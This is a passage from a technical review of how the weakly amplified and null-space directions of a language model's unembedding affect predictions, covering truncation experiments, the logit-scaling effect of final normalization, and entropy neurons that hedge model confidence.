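If the cancelled formula explains the effect, the most probable tokens should differ from one another along the bottom band more than other tokens do. Xu took the two most probable tokens in each document and subtracted their rows in the unembedding. The difference between the rows, $w_1-w_2$, determines the log-odds of the two tokens, so the part of it that lies in the band determines how far a change within the band can shift those odds. Xu measured this part as a share of the squared length,

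$$\frac{\|P(w_1-w_2)\|^2}{\|w_1-w_2\|^2} ,$$

where $P$ projects onto the band. For a random direction the expected share is 5%. For two tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary it equals the band's share of the sum of squared singular values, which is about 2%. For the two leading candidates it was several times 5% in the main test. In the further tests it was 18 to 28% at earlier positions in web text and in the instruction-tuned models, and 9 to 18% on code after 32 or 128 tokens.

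Much of this reflects word frequency. Xu sampled pairs of tokens in proportion to the average probability the model gives them, regardless of context, and their share was already 7.2 to 10.8 times that of a random pair. The share for the actual leading candidates was 1.29 to 1.59 times that of these pairs. The bottom band therefore mainly separates common tokens from one another and barely separates the tens of thousands of rare ones. The particular candidates in a given context account for a smaller part of the effect.

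The average extra loss comes mainly from documents in which the leading pair has a larger share. When Xu sorted the documents into tenths by this share, the extra loss was near or below zero in every tenth with a mean share under 5% and rose only above that level.

Xu split the band's excess prediction change into three parts. Movement of probability between the two leading candidates, such as "cup" and "glass", made up 27 to 51% of it. The largest part, 44 to 64%, was movement between that pair as a whole and the rest of the vocabulary. The remaining 1 to 15% was movement among the other tokens. In eight of the ten models, when the band's change displaced the top token, the runner-up replaced it less often than under random changes. So the band's content often determines whether the leading pair stays ahead of the other tokens, as well as which of the two ranks first.

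In a second experiment, Xu replaced a document's bottom-band component with that of another document whose top token was the first document's runner-up. If the band helps to choose between candidates, the odds should shift towards the donor's. They did in nine models, where in the median document the swap closed 15 to 54% of the gap between the two documents' log-odds beyond what random replacements closed. In Qwen3-8B the figure was 13% and the interval included zero. The shifts were no larger than one would predict from the share of the leading pair's difference that lies in the band, so the experiment provides no evidence of a mechanism beyond this geometry. The shift disappeared with randomly chosen donors, probably because they give almost no probability to either of the first document's candidates.

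If the excess comes from the concentration of probability on a few tokens, it should vanish when the probability spreads out. Dividing all logits by a high temperature before the softmax spreads it. At a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens the prediction, the band's prediction change was 3.6 to 10.4 times that of random changes. At a temperature of 8, it was 0.09 to 0.30 times that of random changes, which matches the ratio of the logit distances almost exactly. This match follows from the pair formulas, since equal probabilities turn $F$ into $D/(2V)$, and the two measures then rank all changes identically.

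The same pattern appeared across documents at a fixed temperature. In the Pythia models, the extra loss was 0.23 to 2.02 nats in the third of documents with the most concentrated predictions and 0.01 to 0.33 nats in the third with the least concentrated.

### Truncating the unembedding by singular value

Replacing a component with its average is the same as deleting the corresponding directions from the unembedding and correcting the bias. Xu used this equivalence to test a common practice in model compression, dropping the directions of a matrix with the smallest singular values. This gives the closest entry-by-entry approximation to the original matrix. Xu deleted 5, 10 and 20% of the directions without retraining the models.

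Truncation by singular value moved the logits less than deleting random directions did in almost every model, but it raised the loss more in every model and at every size, by 0.11 to 1.24 nats at 20%. Xu then ranked the same singular directions by the average Fisher term caused by removing each one, estimated on the 512 set-aside documents, and deleted those with the smallest values. At 20% this raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than random deletion did, and by 0.28 to 1.42 nats less than truncation by singular value. The sets of directions deleted under the two rankings overlapped by at most 27%.

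Another method Xu tested, adapted from a compression technique called SVD-LLM, complicates the interpretation. It picks the subspace whose removal moves the logits least *on the model's actual states*. Although this method is distance-based and uses no information about which tokens are probable, it raised the loss less than the Fisher ranking in eight of the ten models at 5 and 10%, and in nine at 20%. It had more freedom, since it can select any subspace while the Fisher ranking must choose among the singular directions. But its success shows that truncation by singular value also fails for a second reason. A singular value measures how far the logits move per unit of state but doesn't account for how much the states vary along the direction, and they vary a great deal in the bottom band.

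In compression, much of the damage comes from ranking directions by the weights alone, and taking the states into account removes most of it, as Xu notes. But even the adapted SVD-LLM raised the loss more per unit of logit distance than random deletion did in almost every model. Xu also argues that the finding matters for methods that edit a model's knowledge or erase concepts from its states, because they rely on keeping the change in the representation small to prevent side effects, but Xu did not test those methods.

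### Removal tests that found little change

Two other papers deleted the same part of the spectrum and reported almost no effect. Hu and colleagues use the bottom band as the input to their method for flagging false answers, so they needed to show that the band plays little part in choosing tokens. They recomputed the logits of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B without the bottom directions, and the tokens that the models had generated by greedy decoding kept their top rankings. They concluded that the part of the state outside the band dominates token prediction.

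Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, rebuilt the unembedding of Microsoft's Phi-2 without the smallest 5, 10 or 15% of its singular values and tested the model on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy stayed largely the same. Calibration, the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy, improved at some layers and worsened at others, so they saw no clear sign that removing these singular values harms it.

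The multiple-choice result is easy to reconcile with Xu's. Joshi and colleagues scored only the letters that label the answer options, so accuracy depends on which of four tokens ranks highest. Probability can move between those letters and the tens of thousands of other tokens without affecting the score, and movement between the leading pair and the rest was the largest part of the excess that Xu measured. The ranking of the letters also depends only on differences among four rows of the matrix, which may lie mostly outside the bottom band. Joshi and colleagues also report a sudden drop in the last 5% of Phi-2's singular values. If some of the corresponding directions are close to null, deleting them should have little effect. Xu did not test Phi-2.

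Hu and colleagues' result conflicts more directly with Xu's because both used Llama-3.1-8B. Xu therefore repeated their removal on the base version of that model, with the same raw matrix and the same 5% of directions, but on web documents. The model's original top token stayed first in 47% of documents, compared with 68% under random removals of equal length. Hu and colleagues' removal changed the prediction 4.3 times as much as the random removals did.

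Xu ran the same removal on the two Qwen3 models, where the result depends on the measure. Removing the raw bottom band deletes about half to two thirds of the state's squared length in these models, so any change of that size is drastic. The original top token stayed on top in 15 to 16% of documents after this removal and in 5 to 13% after random ones, which makes removing the band look slightly less harmful. But the original top token's median rank fell to 3,434 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37,732 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 57 and 1,110 after random removals. Removing the band also changed the prediction more, 2.0 times as much as random removals in the smaller model and 1.3 times as much in the larger.

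Xu attributes the remaining disagreement to differences in prompts and scoring. Hu and colleagues used question-answering prompts and scored tokens of the models' own answers, whereas Xu used web text cut off at an arbitrary point. In the Pythia models, Xu found the largest extra loss where the prediction was most concentrated, so there is little support for the idea that short factual answers withstand moderate changes because one token is far ahead of the rest. But many tokens in an answer are almost forced, such as the second half of a name, and the band may not matter for those. Running both scoring methods on the same prompts would settle the question.

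Until then, the two experiments support different claims. Hu and colleagues' result indicates that, when a model answers questions, removing the bottom band often leaves the top token unchanged. It does not establish their claim that the band has negligible influence on predictions in general. They also did not compare removing the band with removing random subspaces of the same size, so their test cannot show whether the bottom directions are safer to delete than others.

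### Which directions the result covers

Xu's finding concerns the weakly amplified directions, as is clearest in the Qwen3 models. There, the two or three near-zero directions supplied about 40% of the squared length of Xu's change but hardly moved the logits, so they diluted the measured effect. When Xu left them out and compared the rest of the band with random changes of equal length, the change in the prediction rose from 3.5 to 7.7 times that caused by random changes in one model, and from 4.1 to 8.5 times in the other. The squared movement of the logits was still only about a fifth of that for random changes.

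Nothing similar can happen along the near-zero directions themselves, because $K\le D/4$. For a step of fixed length, the logit distance shrinks with the square of the singular value, so the largest possible prediction change shrinks too. The ratio $F/D$ may be high along such a direction, but $F$ and $D$ are both close to zero. If the divisor is held fixed, a write there leaves the prediction almost unchanged, however the probable tokens are arranged.

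This matters for GPT-2, which Xu did not test. Stolfo and colleagues began their work on entropy neurons, final-layer neurons that adjust a model's confidence, in GPT-2 Small, where the last 12 directions have singular values near zero. Xu's experiments don't contradict their description of those 12 directions as nearly invisible to the logits. That description is less safe for a fixed 1% or 5% of the directions in a model whose singular values have no such drop to near zero.

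Xu's evidence is also limited to the final state, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, on raw text of at most 128 tokens without the formatting that chat models normally see. States altered by a fixed length along random directions may also be unlike any state that the model produces by itself, although the band's change still affected the prediction 3.3 to 21 times as much as the random changes did when Xu left those at their natural length. In that comparison, the band's content moved the logits of Llama-3.1-8B slightly more than the content of a random subspace of the same size, because the model's states depart so far from the average inside the band. The claim that the bottom band barely moves the logits therefore holds only per unit of length.

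## How extra length in the residual stream scales the logits

Xu held the final normalization's divisor fixed in the main experiments. In a running model, the divisor depends on the whole final state, including any part that the unembedding ignores. A write along an exactly null direction therefore still changes the prediction, because it lengthens the state and the normalization then shrinks everything else in it. This is the scale route, as distinct from the direct route, where a write moves the logits while the divisor stays fixed.

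### One factor for every logit

Take the folded and centred unembedding $W$ and split the final state into a part that $W$ reads and a part in its exact null space, perpendicular to the first:

$$r=r_{\text{read}}+r_{\text{null}},\qquad W r_{\text{null}}=0 .$$

For a LayerNorm model, $r$ here means the state after the mean subtraction. Ignoring the tiny constant $\epsilon$ and any shift that all tokens share, the logits are

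$$\ell=\frac{W r_{\text{read}}}{s(r)}+b,\qquad s(r)=\sqrt{\frac{\|r_{\text{read}}\|^2+\|r_{\text{null}}\|^2}{d}} ,$$

where $b$ collects the biases that the model adds after the division. The null part is missing from the numerator but still counts in the divisor. If a layer adds a vector $t$ from the null space, the product $Wr$ stays the same and only $s$ changes:

$$\ell'-b=\frac{s(r)}{s(r+t)}\,(\ell-b) .$$

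The same factor multiplies the state's contribution to every logit. Wendler (2024), in *Confidence regulation using null-space of output embeddings*, makes this argument briefly for a model without biases and concludes that extra content in the null space acts like a higher temperature. The effective temperature is $s(r+t)/s(r)$.

If a fraction $q$ of a state's squared length lies in the null space, the state's contribution to the logits is $\sqrt{1-q}$ times what its readable part would produce with no null-space content. A fraction of 19% reduces this contribution by only a tenth, and a fraction of 75% halves it.

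### A worked example

Suppose the final state is $(2.4,\,1.8,\,0)$ and the vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding rows A $=(5,0,0)$, B $=(0,5,0)$ and C $=(-5,0,0)$. For simplicity, the normalization divides the state by its length and omits the factor $\sqrt d$. The length is 3, so the normalized state is $(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$ and the logits are 4, 3 and −4. The softmax gives A a probability of 0.73 and B 0.27.

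A layer now adds 4 in the third coordinate, where every row of the unembedding matrix is zero. The length grows from 3 to 5 and the normalized state becomes $(0.48,\,0.36,\,0.8)$. The logits become 2.4, 1.8 and −2.4, each 0.6 times its old value. A's probability falls to 0.64 and B's rises to 0.35, but the ranking stays the same. The effect is the same as raising the temperature from 1 to 5/3. Removing the 4 restores A's probability to 0.73, so removing null-space content raises confidence.

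The effect of a small write to the null space depends on what is already there. Starting from a third coordinate of 0, adding 0.5 lengthens the state only from 3 to 3.04 and lowers A's logit from 4 to 3.95. Starting from 4, adding 0.5 shrinks all the logits by 7.5%, and subtracting 0.5 enlarges them by 8.5%. Perpendicular lengths add as squares, so a short write perpendicular to the state hardly lengthens it, whereas a write along existing content changes the length roughly in proportion to its size. A model that maintains some content in the null space can therefore use small writes to lower its confidence by adding to that content or raise it by cancelling some of it.

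The divisor also limits how large a logit can get. Since the normalized state has a fixed length, no token's logit can exceed $\sqrt d$ times the length of its folded row, apart from the bias. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed this limit by replacing the standard deviation in every LayerNorm of the four GPT-2 models with a fixed average, one normalization at a time, and fine-tuning the models for 300 to 800 steps. Losses on most text rose only slightly, but the models became overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034.

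The largest model, GPT-2 XL, had an average loss of 130 on The Pile, a large mixed text collection, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median losses were almost equal (1.09 and 1.01), so a few sequences with extreme losses caused the difference. Baroni and colleagues attribute it to overconfidence on text with tokens that were absent from the fine-tuning data. With a constant divisor, an unusually long state gives unusually large logits, which would produce such a pattern. The scale route may not account for all of the overconfidence, because they removed the divisors throughout the network and suspect that other components contributed too.

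### Biases and the limit of very long states

The factor scales only the state's contribution to the logits, so LayerNorm's constant offset $b=W_U\beta$ does not shrink as the state gets longer. As null-space content grows without limit, the first term of the logits goes to zero and the prediction approaches $\mathrm{softmax}(b)$. A model with RMSNorm and no unembedding bias, such as Llama, has no offset, so its logits all approach zero and its prediction approaches the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

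Biases can also change the ranking. Suppose the toy model adds 0.8 to the logit of B after the division:

| Third coordinate | Length of the state | A / B / C without biases | A / B / C with 0.8 added to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.73 / 0.27 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.45 / 0.00 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.64 / 0.35 / 0.01 | 0.45 / 0.55 / 0.00 |
| 40 | 40.1 | 0.40 / 0.37 / 0.22 | 0.28 / 0.57 / 0.15 |
| Limit | infinite | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.24 / 0.53 / 0.24 |

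The state by itself gives A a lead of 1 over B. This lead shrinks as the scale grows, and once the third coordinate passes 2.25, it is less than the 0.8 advantage B gets from the biases, so B ranks first. An ordinary sampling temperature could not change the ranking, because it divides the biases along with everything else.

The final LayerNorm's bias mostly encodes word frequency, at least in GPT-2 Small. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) took the dot product of this bias with each token's embedding in that model. The dot products had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the tokens' frequencies in the training text. When they deleted the bias, the model's average prediction became flatter, and the divergence between that prediction and the corpus frequencies rose from 0.14 to 0.83. The same deletion raised the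 divergence to 0.34 in GPT-2 Medium and only to 0.17 in the two largest models.

Kobayashi and colleagues did not lengthen any states, but their result suggests that GPT-2 Small should fall back towards common words as extra length shrinks the state's contribution to the logits. In larger versions of GPT-2, the bias holds less of the frequency information, so the fallback need not match the corpus's word frequencies as closely. Fine-tuning can also shift the fallback. After Kobayashi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the bias's correlation with word frequencies in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62.

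Models without the bias can also fall back on word frequency, but they have to write it into the state. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, fitted a single vector $d_{\text{prior}}$ for each of their models such that $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U d_{\text{prior}})$ comes close to the word frequencies of a large corpus. The fit is a least-squares regression on the unembedding weights, and it worked for Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia. They then measured how much of the normalized final state lies along this vector, as a multiple $\lambda$ of its length. Averaged over 200 encyclopedia passages, $\lambda$ starts high and falls as the context accumulates. It stays high if the tokens are shuffled, and jumps back up where one passage gives way to another. In their formula the prediction is

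$$p_t\propto p_{\text{unigram}}(t)^{\lambda}\,L_t ,$$

where $p_{\text{unigram}}(t)$ is the token's frequency and $L_t$ is the factor that the rest of the state contributes.

A write along $d_{\text{prior}}$ directly raises the logits of common tokens and lowers those of rare ones. In a model without biases, a write into the null space instead multiplies the whole normalized readable part by some factor $\alpha<1$, so $\lambda$ becomes $\alpha\lambda$ and $L_t$ becomes $L_t^{\alpha}$. This weakens the frequency prior together with the evidence from the context. Both writes can make a model less confident, but the first moves the prediction towards word frequencies and the second towards a uniform distribution.

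### Directions that are only approximately null

The argument so far needs $Wr_{\text{null}}=0$. Along a singular direction $v_i$ with a small but positive singular value, a write of length $\delta$ acts by both routes:

$$\ell'-b=\frac{s(r)}{s(r+\delta v_i)}(\ell-b)+\frac{\delta\,\sigma_i a_i}{s(r+\delta v_i)} .$$

Suppose the third column of the toy matrix holds −0.3, 0.6 and −0.3 for A, B and C instead of zeros. A unit step in that coordinate now moves the logits a distance of 0.73, about a tenth of the 7.07 for the first coordinate. If a layer adds 4 there, the logits of A and B become 2.16 and 2.28, and B becomes more likely than A, with a probability of 0.53 against 0.47. If the layer adds −4 instead, the state has the same length and the factor is again 0.6, but A's probability rises to 0.78, above the 0.73 it had before either write. The results differ because the direct effect changes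 sign with the write, while the scale effect depends only on the length. So even a direction with a tenth of the usual amplification can change which token ranks first, or make the model more confident when the extra length alone would make it less confident.

With a very large positive write, the normalized state points almost entirely along the third coordinate, and the prediction approaches 0.22, 0.55 and 0.22, the softmax of the unembedding matrix's third column. The prediction approaches the uniform distribution, or the one set by the biases, only if the write direction is exactly null.

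Xu found that both routes operate in real models. After replacing the bottom band's content with its average, Xu let the model recompute the divisor, which multiplies the state's contribution by a common factor, as above. Xu then removed the part of each logit change that was parallel to the original logits, since a common factor produces a change in that direction. The remainder still altered the prediction more than random changes did in all ten models, so uniform rescaling doesn't fully explain the band's effect.

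### What a frozen divisor hides

Direct logit attribution holds the divisor fixed. In the toy model with an exactly null third coordinate, it therefore assigns the component that wrote the 4 a contribution of zero to every token's logit, even though removing that component would raise A's logit from 2.4 to 4.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived a formula that includes the missing effect. With the biases kept apart, it reads

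$$\Delta\ell_t=\left(\frac{s}{s'}-1\right)(\ell_t-b_t)+\frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_t ,$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}_t$ is the change in the component's own share, measured with the old divisor. In the toy case $s/s'$ is 5/3 and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is zero, so A gains $\tfrac23\times2.4=1.6$. The first term involves everything else in the state, which is why a component can have a large effect on logits that it never wrote to.

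Any component that lengthens the state affects the divisor, so the first term is not specific to null directions. Rushing and Nanda studied attention heads, which mostly act on the logits directly. They replaced the output of one last-layer head in Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct answer. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they used the head's output on unrelated text as the replacement, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. A smaller divisor amplifies the remaining logits, which partly hides the loss of the head. Across several models, the effect offset around 30% of a head's direct contribution, on average over many layers. They treat this figure as a rough guide because the measurements were noisy and they capped each one between 0 and 100%.

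Baroni and colleagues compared the two calculations for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For the logit of the correct token, direct logit attribution differed from the exact effect of removing the head by 49% of that effect's average size. In the version with constant divisors, the error was zero, since the two formulas are then identical. The 49% may overstate the consequences for the prediction, because the formulas don't centre the unembedding. Unless Baroni and colleagues centred it beforehand, part of the error is a shift common to all tokens, which the softmax ignores.

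Researchers freeze the divisor anyway, as in *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) and *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), because the logits are then an exact sum of one contribution from each component. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) freezes it when calculating gradients, because removing a component amplifies what remains, which makes important components look less important than they are.

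These reasons hold for components that mainly affect the logits directly. A final-layer component that writes into the null space acts entirely through the rescaling that freezing removes. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) argues that the final rescaling is about the same for all heads at a given step, so leaving it out doesn't change their ranking. This holds for a ranking by direct contributions, but such a ranking puts a null-space component last, however much the component changes the model's confidence.

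More elaborate tools can have the same blind spot. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses one such tool, the Jacobian lens, to compare models. For each token, the lens finds the direction in an earlier layer that most promotes that token, averaged over many contexts. It does this by tracing the token's folded unembedding row back through the layers while holding the final divisor fixed. A change that only makes the final state longer therefore scores zero for every token.

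Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing LayerNorm so that ablations disturb the model less. To find out whether a component uses the scale route, one has to run the same ablation with the divisor frozen and again with the model recomputing it, then compare the results. Stolfo and colleagues did this for the final-layer neurons that regulate confidence.

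## Entropy neurons, which write into the effective null space

Entropy neurons are final-layer neurons with large output weights that write mostly into the effective null space and change how confident a prediction is. Two earlier papers had reported neurons of this kind, found in different ways, before Stolfo and colleagues connected them with the null space of the unembedding.

A neuron in a multilayer perceptron computes a single number, its activation, from the state. It multiplies a fixed vector, its output weights, by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. The size of the write depends on the context, but the neuron always writes along the same line.

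### From regularization neurons to entropy neurons

In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) built a tool that draws a model's computation on one prompt as a graph of its most active parts. While browsing these graphs for GPT-2 Medium, they noticed neurons that were active regardless of the prompt. They checked 100 factual prompts that the model answers correctly. In each of the last six layers, at least one of the 4,096 neurons was among the layer's 100 most active on more than 85% of these prompts.

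These neurons had exceptionally large output weights, but when Katz and Belinkov applied the logit lens to those weights, the distribution over tokens was closer to uniform than for other neurons. The logit lens normalizes first, so a flat distribution suggests that the unembedding amplifies the weights' direction weakly, not that the weight vector is short. Katz and Belinkov guessed that the neurons add a nearly constant bias to the residual stream and named them "regularization neurons", but they ran no causal tests.

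Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, rediscovered the phenomenon while studying which neurons reappear when the same architecture is trained from different random starting weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training, so a weight stays large only if it lowers the loss enough to offset the penalty. They therefore looked at neurons with large weights. Most of the neurons with the largest weights were uninteresting, and the majority of those responded to the token that opens a text.

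In Gurnee and colleagues' GPT-2 Medium replication, neuron 945 in the last layer had the 15th largest weight norm in the model, but its effect on the logits varied less across the vocabulary than that of any other neuron. It was puzzling that training had kept such large weights, since a final-layer neuron can influence only the next-token prediction and this one's output vector hardly moved the logits. Gurnee and colleagues proposed that the neuron acts through the final normalization by enlarging the divisor.

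To test this, they fixed the neuron's activation at a series of values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. As the activation grew, the divisor rose steeply and the rank of the true next token hardly changed. The entropy of the prediction rose too. Entropy,

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t ,$$

is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out, so they named the neuron an entropy neuron. The loss went up or down depending on whether the model had been underconfident or overconfident before.

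They also found a neuron one layer earlier with almost opposite output weights (a cosine similarity of −0.886). Raising its activation lowered both the divisor and the entropy. We would expect the two neurons to have opposite effects if both act through the divisor and the state already has a component along the line their output weights share.

Gurnee and colleagues warned that fixing a neuron's activation at unusual values does not show that the model uses the neuron this way on ordinary text. They also found that raising the activation sometimes lowered the entropy.

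### How to identify an entropy neuron

Stolfo and colleagues left the neurons at their natural activations and set out to explain the mechanism. They began with the final layer of GPT-2 Small and plotted each neuron's weight norm against a score that Gurnee's group had used as well. For a neuron with output weights $w$, the score is

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w)=\mathrm{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{W_U[t]\cdot w}{\|W_U[t]\|\,\|w\|}\right).$$

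The fraction is the cosine similarity between the neuron's output weights and the row of token $t$, and the variance is taken over the whole vocabulary. A neuron that promotes years or second-person pronouns has large cosines for those tokens and a high variance. A neuron that changes all logits by about the same amount has a variance near zero, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. The score divides by the length of $w$, so it does not depend on the size of the neuron's weights. Stolfo and colleagues selected six neurons with very low variance and a large norm.

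They next compared the output weights of these neurons with the singular directions of the unembedding and found that all six write almost exclusively into the 12 near-zero ones. To score any neuron in this way, they measured how much of its length lies in the effective null space,

$$\rho=\frac{\|V_0^\top w\|}{\|w\|} ,$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the bottom singular directions. Because $\rho$ is a ratio of lengths, a high value can still leave a good deal outside. A neuron with $\rho=0.9$ has 81% of its squared length in the null space and 19% outside, so the part outside is 44% as long as the whole vector.

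### Separating the two routes

The weights suggest that the neurons use the scale route, and an ablation can test it. Stolfo and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation by its average over a dataset. If the activation in some context is $n$ and the average is $\bar n$, the final state becomes $r'=r+(\bar n-n)\,w$. They then computed the change in the loss $\mathcal L$ twice:

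$$\mathrm{TE}=\mathbb E\,\bigl|\mathcal L(r,s(r))-\mathcal L(r',s(r'))\bigr| ,\qquad
\mathrm{DE}=\mathbb E\,\bigl|\mathcal L(r,s(r))-\mathcal L(r',s(r))\bigr| .$$

The total effect TE is measured with the divisor recomputed after the ablation, and the direct effect DE with the divisor held at its old value. The quantity $1-\mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ estimates the share of the neuron's effect that comes from the change in the divisor. They preferred this ratio to the size of the scale effect alone, because a neuron with large weights that strongly promotes one token would also change the divisor a lot.

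On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects of 100 randomly chosen final-layer neurons did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger than the direct effect, which for some of them was only a small fraction of the total. Across the final layer, the neurons with the highest $\rho$ also had the largest share of their effect through the scale route.

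LLaMA-2 7B has similar neurons in its final layer. Ablating some of them changes the entropy of the prediction considerably but seldom changes the top token. The same combination of high $\rho$ and a large scale-route share appeared to varying degrees in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B. The scale route accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 30 to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma.

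### What carries the rest

The rest takes the direct route, which a neuron can use by writing partly outside the effective null space or by writing inside it along directions that are only weakly amplified.

The toy model from the discussion of the scale route shows how much the second possibility can matter. Its state was $(2.4,\,1.8)$ in the first two coordinates, and a layer added 4 in the third. Suppose one neuron wrote the 4, its average write is zero, and A is the correct next token. The table compares an unembedding that ignores the third coordinate completely with one whose column for that coordinate is −0.3, 0.6 and −0.3.

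| | Exactly null | Weakly amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before the ablation | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Loss after it, divisor recomputed | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Loss after it, divisor frozen | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Total effect | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Direct effect | 0 | 0.32 |
| Scale-route share | 100% | 29% |

The neuron writes the same vector in both columns, entirely along the least amplified direction, so $\rho=1$ in both. The share still falls from 100% to 29%, about the level of Pythia and Gemma.

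The singular values fit this explanation. They drop sharply at the end in GPT-2 Small and Phi-2, whereas the bottom 1% that Stolfo and colleagues used in the Pythia models contains only weakly amplified directions. LLaMA-2 7B fits less well, since Cancedda's spectrum for the 13B model seems to curve downward without a sudden drop. Stolfo and colleagues themselves suspect that differences in architecture and training settings are responsible, including dropout, which enlarges the null space.

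The share is also only a rough measure, because the two routes can work against each other, and the formula then gives a negative number. If the toy neuron had written −4 in the weakly amplified case, the total effect would be 0.07, the direct effect 0.20 and the share −184%. Averaging absolute changes over thousands of tokens mixes cases where the routes oppose each other with cases where they reinforce each other. A figure of 30 to 40% therefore means that the direct route matters a great deal in Pythia and Gemma, but it does not split the effect into two parts that add up to 100%.

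The scale route extends beyond single neurons. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's state as a combination of learned directions called latents, to study latents in the quasi-null space. Ablating some of them changed the entropy much more than ablating random latents did, and one had a particularly large effect. The change shrank in a follow-up test of whether it runs through RMSNorm. Other latents in the same subspace had a negligible effect on entropy, so lying in the null space is not enough for a direction to control confidence. The model must also vary what it writes there by an amount large enough to matter relative to the length of the rest of the state.

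### Hedging

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small is neuron 2378 in the last layer, written 11.2378 because the model's layers are numbered from 0 to 11. To see what it does on ordinary text, Stolfo and colleagues clipped it, setting its activation back to its average whenever it exceeded that average. Clipping slightly lowered the loss on tokens the model had predicted well, but raised it, sometimes by a lot, on tokens where the model had been confidently wrong. So without clipping, the neuron makes good predictions slightly worse and prevents some of the largest losses. In one passage of web text, the model confidently predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", but the text continues differently. The neuron's high activation at that position reduces the spike in the loss.

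Stolfo and colleagues call this hedging. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, hedging raises it slightly when the favoured token comes next and lowers it much more when an unlikely one does. Suppose a model gives one token 99% and another 1%, and extra length in the null space multiplies the logits by 0.6. The probabilities become 94% and 6%. If the favoured token comes next, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.06. If the other one does, it falls from 4.6 to 2.8. The extra length therefore lowers the average loss only if the favoured token is wrong in more than about 2.8% of such cases, compared with the 1% the model predicted. If the model were well calibrated, the average loss would rise. This explains why Gurnee's group saw the loss move either way, and why an entropy neuron is useful only where the rest of the network is overconfident.

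The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA-2 7B, 31.3228, behaved the same way. Clipping it lowered the entropy, raised the loss on wrong predictions and lowered the loss on correct ones. Stolfo and colleagues also found *token frequency neurons*, which regulate confidence by directly raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency.

### Repeated text

Language models become very confident when text repeats. If a passage contains the tokens A B and later A again, B is a good guess for the next token. Attention heads called induction heads predict B by attending from the second A to the token that followed the first one and promoting that token. In a case study of this setting, Stolfo and colleagues repeated a sequence of 100 tokens of web text, so every token in the second half was a copy.

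In GPT-2 Small, both the loss and the entropy fell sharply during the second pass. Among the final-layer neurons, entropy neurons showed the largest changes in activation, and four of the six changed substantially. The average activation of neuron 11.2378 rose to about 9. Stolfo and colleagues then clipped each neuron's activation during the second pass to its average from the first. Clipping 11.2378 reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 raised it slightly, so those two had been making the model more confident, while 11.2378 had been making it less confident.

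The 70% is relative to an entropy that the repetition had already made small. Exact duplication is also an extreme case, because the copied token is always correct in the second pass and any added uncertainty can only make the prediction worse. Hedging is useful in ordinary text, where a repetition may break off. Stolfo and colleagues therefore also collected 1,000 passages in which a sequence of six tokens naturally occurs twice. Neuron 11.2378 again had the largest effect, but clipping it lowered the entropy by at most 20%. Another neuron, 11.2870, was active mainly on the first few tokens of a repetition. Its effect makes sense in a text that mentions "Mr. Smith" and later continues with "Mr.", since a different name could follow.

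To test whether induction heads cause the rise in 11.2378, Stolfo and colleagues made them inactive by forcing them to always attend to the first token of the text, where inactive heads usually attend. They did this to the three heads in layers 5 and 6 that scored highest on a test of induction, and to six comparison heads in the same layers that do not perform induction.

Switching off the leading induction head lowered the neuron's activation during the second pass from about 9 to about 4. Switching off either of the other two alone made little difference, but switching off all three brought the activation close to its first-pass level. Switching off the comparison heads had little effect. The leading head had a clear causal effect on five of the six entropy neurons. It raised the activation of neuron 11.2870 at the start of a repetition and lowered it afterwards.

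The heads might pass on which token to copy, or only the fact that the text is repeating. To separate these possibilities, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over the second pass, which erases the particular token and keeps what all repetitions have in common. The activation of neuron 11.2378 fell only from about 9 to about 8, so most of its response depends on a general signal that induction is under way. But that signal is not sufficient by itself, because the neurons barely responded when they inserted the same average output during the first pass, where nothing repeats.

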